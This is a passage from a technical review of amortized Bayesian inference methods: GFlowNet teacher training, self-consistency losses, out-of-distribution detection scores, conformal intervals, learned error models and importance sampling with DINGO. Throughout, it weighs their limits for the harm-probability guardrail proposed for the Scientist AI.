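These are the two products described earlier, where P_F(τ) is the probability of the steps, P_B(τ | h) is the probability of undoing them, and Z is the learned constant. The program can calculate δ for any sequence of steps, so it can train the network on its own samples (*on-policy* training) or on samples from another source (*off-policy* training). The choice of source affects which errors training can correct, but it doesn't change the optimum.

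Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, used this freedom to train two GFlowNets together, a Student that learns the target distribution and a Teacher that learns to generate candidates on which the Student's loss is high. The Teacher's training weights the Student's squared error 20 times as heavily when the Student generates a candidate too rarely as when it generates one too often. It also favors candidates with a high weight in the target. The Student trains on a mixture of its own samples, the Teacher's samples and examples stored earlier in training.

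One test used a four-dimensional grid with 32 positions on each side. Regions of very low weight surround the best cells, and a decoy region of moderate weight lies between them. Another test used a mixture of 25 separate peaks as the target. For the grid, the table shows how many of the best cells each method found. For the mixture, it shows two estimates of each method's error in nats, one averaged over the network's own samples and the other over samples from the target.

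| Source of training samples | Best cells found on the grid | Mixture error, network's own samples | Mixture error, target samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 17 | 1.11 | 18.32 |
| The network with added noise | 24 | 1.06 | 15.14 |
| Replay of high-weight candidates | 120 | 0.75 | 12.10 |
| Replay of high-loss candidates | 47 | 0.28 | 1.83 |
| Teacher | 247 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The Teacher did best on every measure. Replay can return only to candidates that the program has already found, whereas the Teacher is a network and can generalize to similar candidates that haven't been sampled. The mixture results also show that a network's error on its own samples can easily understate how much it has missed. A sampler that reproduced a third of the target perfectly and left out the rest would have an error of log 3, or 1.1 nats, on its own samples, which is about what on-policy training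 scored. The error on samples from the target was much larger, but those samples aren't available in a real search.

The formula for the grid implies 1,296 best cells, which together hold about 95 per cent of the total weight. Even the Teacher found only 19 per cent of these cells, and on-policy training found about 1 per cent. The Teacher can also miss places where the Student errs, because it learns about those errors only from candidates that the program has tried. Kim and colleagues show that the joint training can settle on a perfect Student, but their result covers only the region that the training samples reach.

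In the 2025 research plan for the Scientist AI, the network that generates theories faces the same difficulty, since it may never visit the region where a good theory lies. The plan treats errors of detail in the theories already found as a separate problem. For these, it proposes confidence intervals around the network's probabilities and a stricter guardrail threshold when the intervals are wide. But an interval that reflects only the theories already found would not widen to account for a missing one. Blind search for missing theories would be hopeless, since a theory that takes 100 bits to describe is one of about 10^30 candidates of that length. The network therefore has to use patterns to guess where to look.

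### A minimum weight for questions about harm

The minimum training weight that Bengio and colleagues require for safety queries makes the choice of π part of their safety case. The designers fix a harmful event H, such as a fatal explosion. If Q_safe is the set of safety queries, which includes every query whose released answer could change the probability of H, then π must satisfy

π(Q_safe) ≥ τ_s, for some chosen τ_s > 0

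As the coverage bound showed, this floor limits only the average error over the whole set. If τ_s is 10 per cent, a training program can satisfy it by using that entire share on one easy question about one chemical plant. A stronger rule would divide Q_safe into groups and set a minimum for each. With 10,000 groups, equal minimums and a total of 10 per cent, each group would get one training query in 100,000, or 10,000 examples in a training run of a billion queries. But someone would have to define the groups, and a danger that nobody had thought of would not have its own group.

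Deciding which queries belong in Q_safe is itself difficult. Even an answer about when a replacement pump will arrive might persuade an operator to run a damaged pump for another month. To know whether an answer can change the probability of an explosion, the designers need a good model of its consequences, but they are training the Predictor to provide that model. If they select queries using the Predictor's own estimates, they will leave out queries whose danger the Predictor underestimates, and training will not correct those errors. If they include every query that might conceivably matter, almost any π will meet the floor and the requirement will have little effect. The designers also have to choose H, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question and do not try to resolve.

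The requirement also includes a symmetry condition. If a relabelling of future random events leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, a query and its relabelled version must have the same training weight. This prevents the choice of training queries from favouring one of two equally probable outcomes. It may also limit how far designers can oversample harm. Suppose an explosion has a prior probability of 1 per cent that depends only on future chance, and relabellings can turn it into any of 99 harmless events that are equally probable and do not overlap. Questions about the explosion must then have the same weight as questions about each harmless event, so they can make up at most 1 per cent of training. The limit could be lower for rarer harms. The practical effect depends on how many such relabellings the query language can express, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

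### Training on real data whose true parameters are unknown

All the methods so far need either a simulated outcome to score or a list of candidates to weigh. Real data seem to offer neither to a network that infers parameters, because nobody knows which parameter values produced them. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, found a way to train on such data by rearranging Bayes' rule:

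p(x) = p(x | θ) · p(θ) ÷ p(θ | x)

The left side does not depend on θ, so the right side must be the same for every θ. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, with a uniform prior, the posterior density is 1,320 · θ^7 (1−θ)^3, and the ratio on the right is 1/1,320 at every bias. If a network ignored the tosses and returned the uniform prior, the ratio would be θ^7 (1−θ)^3, which is about 2.3 times as large at a bias of 0.7 as at 0.5. We can detect the error from this variation without knowing the coin's true bias.

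The *self-consistency loss* measures this variation:

variance over θ of [ log p(x | θ) + log p(θ) − log q(θ | x) ]

If the variance is zero for all θ, then q(θ | x) equals p(x | θ) · p(θ) divided by some constant. Because q must integrate to one, the constant must be p(x), so q is the correct posterior. The argument applies to any dataset x, whether it came from the simulator, a laboratory or another model. Designers can therefore add any data to training without changing the optimum, as long as they can calculate the prior and the likelihood.

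Training minimizes a weighted sum of this loss and the usual one. At each step, the program computes the log loss on simulated pairs of parameters and data. It also takes some datasets without known parameters, draws values of θ for each one from the network's current answer (32 values in one experiment), and computes the variance. In theory the self-consistency loss would be enough on its own, but on an untrained network it can take extreme values and make training diverge. For problems with many parameters, Mishra and colleagues leave it out for the first few passes through the data and then phase it in.

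The simplest test by Mishra and colleagues extends the Gaussian example above to ten parameters, with one measurement of each. They trained a network on 1,024 simulations and used the self-consistency loss to train it on 32 more datasets without parameter values, whose measurements centred on 3. On measurements near 2, a network trained on simulations alone reported almost no uncertainty. Such measurements are not extreme, since about 3 per cent of simulated datasets lie farther from the centre. With the self-consistency loss, the posterior was almost exactly right, and it stayed accurate for measurements well beyond 3, far from all the training data. Adding just four datasets clearly improved the results. Datasets from the same distribution as the simulations did not bring the same benefit far from the centre, so the added data had to be at least somewhat unusual.

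A test on a model of nerve cells added training data from parameters spread more widely than the prior allows, but kept the original prior's density in the loss. On 1,000 datasets from a shifted range of parameters, the resulting network's predictions were less biased than the ordinary network's in almost every case.

The results on real data were more mixed. Mishra and colleagues modelled yearly air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States, with five parameters for each country. They trained on 1,024 simulations and real data from 4, 8 or all 15 countries. The table shows the average distance between the network's posterior and that of a long MCMC run over all 15 countries, where zero is a perfect match.

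| Parameter | Simulations only | With 4 countries | With 8 countries | With 15 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Effect of the previous change in traffic | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Effect of income per person | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| Size of the random variation | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

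With all 15 countries in training, the errors nearly vanished. This helps an analyst who already has the data, but it doesn't test the network on new countries. The column for 8 countries gives some indication of how it would do on those. If training had removed all error for those 8 and left the other 7 unchanged, and the errors had been spread evenly across countries, the distance for the previous change in traffic would have fallen to 0.075. It fell to 0.054, so the other countries probably benefited too. For the random variation, the distance was 0.170, above the 0.142 given by the same calculation, so there is no sign that the improvement carried over to the other countries.

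The loss can also be low when the network's answer is wrong, because the program draws θ from that answer. Suppose the correct posterior has two separate peaks and the network has found only one. If its answer has the right shape around that peak, the ratio is constant at nearly every θ drawn, so the variance is close to zero and the missing peak hardly affects the loss. The same problem occurs in a GFlowNet that trains on its own samples. Drawing some values of θ from the prior would help when there are few parameters.

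p(x) is also useful for comparing models, because it measures how well a whole model predicts the data. In *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of using networks to compare models. They found that methods that first estimate the parameters and then calculate p(x) consistently did better than networks that output the comparison directly. They recommend combining such methods with self-consistency training on real data.

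Improvements on one dataset can disappear when training moves on to another. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, trained a regression network on simulations, then trained it further with the self-consistency loss on ten datasets, one after another. By the end, it was less accurate than a network trained only on the simulations. Continuing to train on one sample of 100 rows from each earlier dataset largely prevented this. The problem did not appear in a series of psychology experiments whose data were all similar. Designers who add new kinds of query to π therefore also need to keep some of the old ones.

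The method mainly requires a likelihood that the program can calculate. When a second network estimates the likelihood instead, the two networks can agree and both be wrong. For example, one could return the prior as its posterior for every dataset, while the other gave each dataset a likelihood that didn't vary with the parameters. The ratio would then be constant and the self-consistency loss zero, although neither network had learned anything from the data. The ordinary loss on simulations rules this out where simulations are plentiful. In the Gaussian test, self-consistency still helped when a network estimated the likelihood, but the errors were larger, especially in the width of the posterior.

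This limits what the method could do for the Scientist AI, in which neural networks would have to estimate the likelihoods too. Unlabelled records about a new technology could then bring the networks' estimates closer to agreement, but ensuring that the agreed answer is correct would require another source of information.

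## Detecting unfamiliar observations and queries

Some queries in use will be unlike any training query, however carefully designers choose the training set, so designers need a way to recognize these queries before anyone acts on the answers. Statisticians who work with simulators have studied this problem for several years, mostly for cases where the data may be unusual but the question stays the same. Their main tool is the *detection score*, which measures how much a dataset differs from the simulations. Li and colleagues use it as the first check in their workflow.

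### How posterior networks fail on strange data

*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) presented the first benchmark of neural inference methods on data that did not fit the simulator. The simplest test used 100 measurements from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The networks received two summaries of the data, the average and the sample standard deviation. After training, the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the measurements. This raised the sample standard deviation to about √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, whereas in the training simulations it was almost always between 0.8 and 1.2.

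The higher value should not have affected the answer, because the model fixes the standard deviation at 1, so the sample standard deviation carries no information about the mean. But training had never included a value like 2.24, so the loss did not penalize networks that reacted to it. All three types of network gave badly wrong posteriors, and two of them placed their probability in entirely separate ranges. Accuracy also fell when the researchers retrained with other random seeds, but unpredictably each time, so no fixed adjustment could have corrected it.

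Exact inference with a wrong model fails more predictably than amortized inference. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that MCMC with a wrong model converges on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the real process in KL divergence. For a coin that wears down, this would be the coin's average rate of heads, which is at least easy to interpret.

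Cannon and colleagues tried two remedies on three models, each with 50 datasets that they distorted to increasing degrees. They used a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss, and they averaged the posteriors of separately trained networks. Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither prevented every failure. Averaging works best when the networks err in different directions, because the average is then wide. On the Gaussian model, however, the average was sometimes no more conservative than a typical single network. Approximate Bayesian computation, an older method that keeps the parameters whose simulations came closest to the data, performed well on two of the three models.

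### Measuring distance between summaries

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, developed the standard way to warn users of such failures. It uses the summary numbers, z, that the network computes from each dataset. Ordinary training lets these numbers follow any distribution. Schmitt and colleagues add a term to the loss that pushes them towards independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1:

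−log q(θ | z) + γ · MMD²(summaries, Gaussian)

Here γ sets the weight of the new term, and MMD is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If z and z′ are independent draws from one distribution, and w and w′ from the other, then

MMD² = E k(z, z′) + E k(w, w′) − 2 · E k(z, w)

The similarity function k is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions are the same, points are as similar across the groups as within them, so the terms cancel. In theory the extra term does not change the best posterior, because it rearranges the summaries without losing information.

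After training, the analyst passes fresh simulations through the network and measures how much the MMD varies between groups of simulated datasets. The threshold is the value that only 5 per cent of these comparisons exceed. The analyst then computes the MMD between the summaries of the real data and those of the simulations, and treats a result above the threshold as a warning that the real data may differ from the simulations.

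For a single dataset, analysts often use the *Mahalanobis distance* D instead:

D² = (z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m)

where m and C are the mean and covariance of the simulated summaries. If training has made the summaries exactly Gaussian with unit variance, D² is just the sum of their squares. With four summaries, it exceeds 9.5 for 5 per cent of simulated datasets.

Schmitt and colleagues ran one of their tests on a model of how quickly people make decisions. They replaced a tenth of the simulated reaction times with fast guesses, slow responses or both, and compared the network's posterior with one from a long MCMC run. Both columns of the table are MMD values, so zero would be a perfect match.

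| Reaction times | Distance from MCMC posterior | Distance from training summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The score rose with the error, but it tracked the error less reliably in a test on handwritten digits. A network learned to infer writing style from images of the digits 0 to 4 and was then tested on either more extreme styles or new digits. When the network also had the digit's label, the score was 2.47 for images of the digit 9 and 0.17 for extreme styles, even though the errors were larger for extreme styles (0.90 against 0.69). Both scores were well above the 0.03 for familiar images, so the method did detect both changes.

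Another test used an epidemic model of the early months of COVID-19 in Germany. The researchers simulated data from three altered models and set the test to raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time. With five time series from the same altered model, the test almost always raised an alarm. With a single series, it raised one 99.8 per cent of the time for a model without public health interventions, 79 per cent for one without the reporting process and 63 per cent for one without a carrier stage. The test raised no alarm on Germany's actual case numbers, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that their model was well specified for the period. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test would have missed the lack of a carrier stage 37 per cent of the time. The single-series figures are the relevant ones for a guardrail, because its queries would arrive one at a time.

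The current software library BayesFlow 2 includes the MMD test. Kühmichel and colleagues write that users can also apply any other outlier score to the summaries, including the Mahalanobis distance. They call such scores a proxy for extrapolation error.

### What a distance can miss

A summary network may discard the feature that makes a dataset unusual. In another of Schmitt and colleagues' tests, networks had to infer two means from 100 data points, a task for which two summary numbers are enough. A network with only two summaries detected data from a different prior but missed data with the wrong variance and data contaminated with foreign noise. A network with four summaries detected all three kinds of data.

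The network with two summaries also gave better answers on the data it failed to flag, because it had discarded the spread of the points and an unusual spread could hardly affect its estimate of the means. The network with four summaries kept the spread, which made the unusual data detectable but also distorted the posterior. Kühmichel and colleagues recommend at least two to four times as many summaries as parameters, which should help detection but may make the answers more sensitive to unusual data.

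Discarding a feature of the data is harmless only if the assumed model correctly treats it as irrelevant. For example, a network that keeps only the counts of heads and tails would treat 100 heads followed by 100 tails as an ordinary sequence, even if the coin's bias had changed with wear. The detection score would then not show that the fixed-bias model forecasts that coin's flips badly.

Olischläger and colleagues propose a test for whether the summaries lose information about the parameters. It finds the combination of parameters that the summaries predict worst and reports the correlation, which is close to 1 if the summaries represent every parameter well. The order of the tosses is not a parameter of the fixed-bias model, so a network could pass this test and still fail to detect the worn coin.

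Adding summaries also makes D² less sensitive to a change in any one of them. With four summaries, if three are at typical values, the fourth has to be about 2.5 standard deviations from its mean to push D² past the 5 per cent threshold. With 192 summaries, as in the epidemic model, the threshold is about 225 and a single summary has to be nearly 6 standard deviations out. A larger network may still register more kinds of unfamiliar observation.

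Scores based on probability density can rate unfamiliar data as more likely than familiar data. With 192 independent standard Gaussians, nearly all samples lie about 14 units from the centre, yet the density at the centre is typically e^96 times the density at a sample. If a broken sensor produced a flat signal that the network mapped to the centre, that signal would have the highest possible density and a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although almost no simulated dataset falls there. An analyst can catch this case by also flagging distances that are too small. Using a network to learn the density adds further errors, and Cannon and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such models generalize poorly to unfamiliar data.

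### When detection cannot be learned

Learning theory shows that better scores cannot remove some limits on detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems and gives conditions under which detection is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves another impossibility theorem that holds even for an algorithm with unlimited training data.

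In this setting, the algorithm learns only from samples of a familiar distribution and must then sort a mixture of familiar and foreign data. The *risk* of a detector is the probability that it puts an item in the wrong group. The algorithm may draw any number of samples, provided that it eventually stops. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, it must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a detector whose risk is within ε of the lowest possible.

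Theorem 2 states that no algorithm can do this for every pair of distributions on n-dimensional space whose supports do not overlap. A perfect detector exists for each pair, since no point belongs to both supports. But any finite set of samples leaves gaps, and a gap might contain foreign data or familiar data not yet sampled. The samples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them.

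Extra assumptions can make detection possible.

| What the algorithm can assume | Can it learn to detect foreign data? |
|---|---|
| The supports do not overlap | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar or the foreign density varies smoothly | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar support is convex | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes, but no fixed number of samples is enough for all cases |

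If the supports are more than a distance τ apart, for example, the algorithm can accept every point within τ of a training sample and flag the rest. It will never accept foreign data, and its false alarm rate falls to zero as samples accumulate, though this can require a great many samples. If the familiar data fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1, covering the cube takes at least 3.9 billion samples.

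The designers of an amortized network know more than the theorem assumes, because they wrote the program that generates the training queries. For the coin network, one line of code can flag every sequence longer than 20 tosses. A program can also check whether a question written in words appeared in training, but nearly every question would be absent. Users need to know whether the network generalizes correctly from its training questions to the new one. A score can indicate that only under some assumption about how new questions differ from training questions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work well because real data happen to have convenient properties.

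### Intervals from calibration queries

A system could attach an interval to its answer instead of flagging the query. For uncertainty from limited computation, Bengio and colleagues suggest *conformal prediction* in their 2025 research plan. This method derives intervals from past errors. Suppose the designers have 99 calibration queries with known correct answers. They sort the sizes of the network's errors on these queries and take the 95th smallest. For a new query, they report the network's answer plus or minus that amount.

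The guarantee requires the new query to be *exchangeable* with the calibration queries, meaning that every ordering of the 100 queries is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error with at least 95 per cent probability. This reasoning requires no assumptions about the network, so the guarantee holds even for a bad one, although the intervals will be wide.

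If deployment queries come from a different distribution, coverage can fall by up to the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose questions about new technologies make up 1 per cent of calibration queries and 20 per cent of queries in use. The intervals could miss the correct answer on all of these questions and still cover 95 per cent of calibration queries, but coverage in use could drop to about 77 per cent. If calibration and deployment queries do not overlap at all, the guarantee disappears. Weighting the calibration queries by λ/π can restore it, but only if the designers know this ratio and it is finite, much as in the coverage bound.

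The Scientist AI's computational error is also hard to measure because doing so requires the exact posterior Pₙ, which nobody can calculate for most questions. Designers could calibrate on recorded outcomes instead, but they would learn little about rare harms. Whether an action has a 5 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the prediction "no explosion" is right at least 95 per cent of the time, which satisfies a 95 per cent guarantee. The guarantee therefore does not distinguish the two risks, although a guardrail would have to.

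### Strange questions

The detectors described above score only the evidence x. *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference*, a review of the field, also describes the problem as observed data falling outside the simulations. A system that answers many questions needs a score for the whole query (x, y), but there is much less work on such scores.

One could apply the same mathematics to a joint summary of evidence and question, which can detect strange combinations that separate checks would miss. Suppose one number summarizes the evidence and another the question, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 in training. A query with both numbers at 1.5 has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5, while a query with one at 1.5 and the other at −1.5 has a distance of 6.7, although each number is ordinary by itself.

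The hard part is finding summaries that reflect what makes a question difficult. An ordinary question in an unusual dialect may be far from the training data, while "Is it safe to restart the pump?" is close to thousands of training questions even if someone has just connected the pump to an untested reactor. If the query does not mention the reactor, no score computed from the query can detect the problem. Even if the query mentions it, a summary network trained on plants without such reactors may discard that detail, just as the network with two summaries discarded the spread. The reliability estimate that Bengio described in the 80,000 Hours interview would have to overcome these difficulties.

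### Modelling the mismatch

Some statisticians instead try to make the network's answers robust by including the mismatch in the model. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022), an early example, adds an *error model*, which describes how real observations might differ from simulated ones, and uses it to correct the observation and to show where the simulator is wrong.

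*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) learns the error model from real data whose true parameters are unknown. Its method, RVNP, first trains one network to imitate the simulator's likelihood and another to output the posterior. It then assumes that each real observation equals a simulated one plus Gaussian noise, and adjusts the noise and the posterior together to make the real observations as probable as possible. Finally, it trains the posterior network further on simulations with that noise added.

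They tested it with 100,000 simulations and 10,000 observations that stood in for real ones but were simulated from an altered model. The table compares the calibration of four methods on 1,000 new observations. Zero means good calibration, negative values mean overconfidence and positive values underconfidence. The RVNP column is for the version in which the noise can vary with the parameters.

| Task and mismatch | Ordinary network | Self-consistency training | Fixed error model | RVNP |
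|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells, with dead cells missing | −0.44 | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic, with weekend reporting delays | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum, with noisier measurements | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Spectra from an unusual group of stars | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The fixed error model worked when it resembled the real mismatch and failed badly on the stars. The poor results for self-consistency training do not contradict the good ones that Mishra and colleagues reported. The method is designed to recover the posterior of the stated model, which can itself be overconfident when the model is wrong, and here it also required a network's estimate of the likelihood. RVNP's advantage was mainly in its uncertainty estimates. On the pendulum, the ordinary network estimated the parameters more accurately than RVNP, but its intervals were much too narrow.

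RVNP requires a mismatch that recurs. It was stable with more than 100 real observations but gave poor coverage with very few, so it could not learn the error from a single unprecedented event. The form of the error model also matters, because one cannot tell from the data alone whether a discrepancy comes from the parameters or the measurement. If a scale always reads 3 grams too high, noise centred on zero cannot represent the fault, and the method may overestimate the objects' weights. O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that bias can remain when the error model does not fit.

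Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, deal with outliers, such as readings from a faulty instrument. In ordinary Bayesian inference each measurement multiplies the posterior by its likelihood, so one extreme value can have a huge effect. Bharti and colleagues prove that its influence is unbounded when a neural network estimates the likelihood. They replace the log likelihood with a loss based on the slope of the log density, and give each measurement a weight

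w = 1/(1 + d²)

where d is its distance from the bulk of the data. The main term of the loss uses w², so a measurement at a distance of 10 counts about 10,000 times less than one at the centre. They prove that a small contamination, wherever it lies, then has a bounded influence on the posterior. The theorem requires the weights to shrink fast enough to offset the growth of the fitted density's derivatives, and the prior to do the same for extreme parameter values. The bound is finite but not necessarily small.

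In one test, Bharti and colleagues moved about 10 of 100 measurements far to one side and repeated the experiment 20 times. The 95 per cent credible region from the ordinary likelihood network never contained the true parameters, while the regions from both versions of the new method always did. The faster version took about 5 seconds per dataset. The guarantee covers only outliers, and they leave other kinds of mismatch to future work.

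This method also assumes that most of the measurements are sound, which may be the wrong assumption for a guardrail. If nine temperature sensors in a chemical plant show normal readings and the tenth shows a dangerous one, the tenth may be faulty, or it may be the only one near a fire. A method that gives outliers almost no weight would effectively discard the tenth reading in either case.

Both approaches also change the target distribution. RVNP approximates the posterior of an expanded model, and Bharti and colleagues' method gives a distribution that does not follow from Bayes' rule. These distributions may be more useful to users than the posterior of a wrong model, but neither approach makes a network converge to the Pₙ that the Scientist AI's safety argument relies on.

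### The cost of not answering

The simplest response to a flagged query is to abstain. Suppose a guardrail receives a million queries a day, of which 1,000 concern new kinds of action, and its detector flags 80 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 50,750 queries a day, more than 98 per cent of them ordinary. Reviewing every flagged query for ten minutes would take over 1,000 people working eight-hour days. Operators who see so many false alarms will be tempted to override the system.

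Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more new actions. With 192 Gaussian summaries, cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 0.1 per cent raises the shift needed in a single summary from about 6 to about 8 standard deviations.

Abstention can also make a system look better than it is. In the example, the guardrail answers 949,250 queries, including 200 about new actions. If it is wrong about half of those 200 and right about everything else, its error rate on answered queries is about 0.01 per cent, even though it answers correctly for only 100 of the 1,000 new actions. Designers should therefore report results separately for the queries that matter most, including how many the system answered and how many of those answers were right.

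A cautious default probability has the same problem as giving no answer. If the system answers 50 per cent whenever a query is unfamiliar, a guardrail with a 1 per cent threshold will block the action. The guardrail would block new remedies as well as new dangers, because both are unfamiliar. Early in an epidemic, when every dataset about the disease is unfamiliar, officials would have to act without the system's help.

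## Correcting an answer when the query arrives

When a system detects a query outside the network's training distribution, it can refine the network's answer with extra computation on that query instead of refusing to answer. If the prior and the likelihood can be calculated, this computation brings in information from outside the network and can often turn a poor posterior into a good one. But if the network has missed part of the posterior entirely, the usual corrections may miss it too. Nobody can calculate a likelihood for open-ended questions in natural language, so the Scientist AI's designers propose averaging the network's own answers to related questions.

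### Reweighting the network's draws

Importance sampling, the second step in Li and colleagues' workflow, follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an analyst wants the posterior average of some quantity f(θ), such as 1 − θ, the probability of tails for a coin with bias θ. By Bayes' rule this is

E[ f | x ] = ∫ f(θ) p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ ÷ ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ

Multiplying and dividing by the network's density q(θ | x) inside each integral turns both into averages over the network's draws:

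E[ f | x ] = E over θ ∼ q of [ w(θ) f(θ) ] ÷ E over θ ∼ q of [ w(θ) ]

w(θ) = p(x | θ) p(θ) ÷ q(θ | x)

The program draws n values from the network, calculates a weight for each, divides the weights by their sum and takes the weighted average of f. A value gets a small weight if the network produces it too often. The average weight before normalization estimates p(x), the *evidence*. The identity holds only if q is positive wherever the posterior is.

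Reweighting can correct an answer when the query is far outside the training distribution. Suppose a coin network treats 200 heads in 200 tosses like 20 heads in 20, and so gives tails a probability of 4.5 per cent. Its density for the bias θ is proportional to θ^20, while the correct posterior is proportional to θ^200, so the weights are proportional to θ^180. The weighted average converges to the correct 0.5 per cent because the weights use the likelihood of all 200 tosses.

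The *effective sample size* measures how much the unequal weights cost:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

n_eff equals n when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one draw has nearly all the weight. The ratio n_eff/n is the *sampling efficiency*. It is about 20 per cent for the coin network, so 10,000 draws are about as informative as 2,000 from the correct posterior.

Overconfidence is harder to repair. A network as overconfident as the straight-line network would return the posterior for about 137,000 heads in a row and give tails a probability of 0.0007 per cent. Reweighting 10,000 of its draws raises this only to about 0.003 per cent, because none of the draws is close to the biases that are likely under the correct posterior.

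The *Pareto k* diagnostic gives a warning in such cases. The analyst fits a curve to the largest weights, assuming that the share of weights above a high value t falls in proportion to t^(−1/k). The weights have a finite variance if k is below 0.5, and a common rule is to reject the result if k is above 0.7. For the overconfident coin network, k is 1 − 201/137,000, or about 0.999. For the underconfident network, k is below zero because the weights have an upper limit.

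Sampling efficiency alone can be misleading, because it can seem acceptable even when the variance of the weights is infinite. For example, if the correct posterior is a Gaussian and the network's is a Gaussian half as wide, k is 0.75 and the variance is infinite. The efficiency is typically about 15 per cent with 10,000 draws, but would typically fall to about 3 per cent with a million.

### A missed peak with healthy weights

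Both diagnostics use only the network's own draws, so they cannot detect a region that the network never samples. Suppose an action is harmful only if an unknown quantity θ is positive. The correct posterior has two Gaussian peaks with a standard deviation of 1, one at −5 with 80 per cent of the probability and one at 5 with 20 per cent. The network's answer covers only the first peak and is 10 per cent too wide there.

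Near −5, the weights vary only because the widths differ slightly. The efficiency is 98 per cent and k is below zero, so both diagnostics look excellent. The reweighted probability of harm is zero, but the correct figure is 20 per cent. Only about one draw in 365,000 is positive, so 10,000 draws have a 97 per cent chance of including none.

More draws would fix this in theory, because a Gaussian is positive everywhere and so the identity holds, but the network would produce a value of 5 or more only about once in 20 billion billion draws. The average weight is also too low, at 80 per cent of the correct evidence, but an analyst would need a separate estimate of the evidence to notice this.

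The log loss discourages a network from missing peaks during training. Missing the peak on this dataset adds about 7.8 nats to the loss, far more than most errors do. But as with other errors, this barely affects the average loss if such datasets are rare in training. A network is therefore least likely to miss a peak on the kinds of data it often saw in training, where its answers need the least correction.

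### Forty-two black hole mergers

Gravitational-wave astronomy is a demanding test of reweighting. When two black holes merge, the LIGO and Virgo detectors record a brief signal, from which astronomers infer 15 parameters, such as the masses, spins and distance. *Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation* (2021) introduced DINGO, a network that cut the analysis of one event from about a day to 20 seconds when the data were consistent with its training distribution. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022), Dax, Green and colleagues added importance sampling and analysed 42 mergers with 100,000 draws each.

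They used two physical models of the signal. The median efficiency was 10.9 per cent with the faster model and 4.4 per cent with the slower one, often a hundred times better than standard samplers. With the slower model, the whole procedure took about 10 hours per event, while standard methods would have taken several months. An efficiency of 11 per cent is good for so many parameters. A network would have the same efficiency if the posterior consisted of 15 independent Gaussians and the network made each one 42 per cent too wide.

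The corrections were sometimes substantial. For the event GW151012, Dax and colleagues compared DINGO's posteriors for single parameters with those from a long MCMC run. Reweighting reduced the average divergence between them from 0.0090 to 0.0007 nats. For the worst parameter, the divergence fell from 0.0534 to 0.0022 nats, just above the 0.002 threshold astronomers use for treating two results as indistinguishable.

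Reweighting also showed that, after training, the network had often failed to learn one parameter, the phase of the orbit, and returned the prior for it. This did not seem to harm the other estimates, but it greatly reduced the efficiency. Dax and colleagues therefore left the phase out of the network's task and sampled it directly from the likelihood, using a grid of 5,001 values.

Bad data produced much lower efficiencies. The table gives examples for the faster signal model.

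| Data | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| GW150914, the first merger that astronomers detected | 28.8% |
| Median of the 42 events | 10.9% |
| GW200129, which includes a detector glitch and may not fit either signal model | 0.1% |
| GW200322, which may be only noise | 0.0% |
| A glitch with no signal | about 0.001% |

The efficiency also dropped, from 1.48 to 0.006 per cent, when the researchers constructed false data to make a simpler version of the network return GW150914's posterior. This is strong evidence that reweighting can detect failures that can't be seen in the network's output. Unlike a detection score, reweighting tests the answer itself against the likelihood, so it can accept unusual data on which the network did well.

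A low efficiency can come from a glitch, a poor signal model or a mass near the edge of the training prior, so it does not identify the cause. Some events with low efficiency still had accurate estimates for each individual parameter. Reweighting corrects only the network error, so the result may still describe the event badly if the assumed model leaves out glitches.

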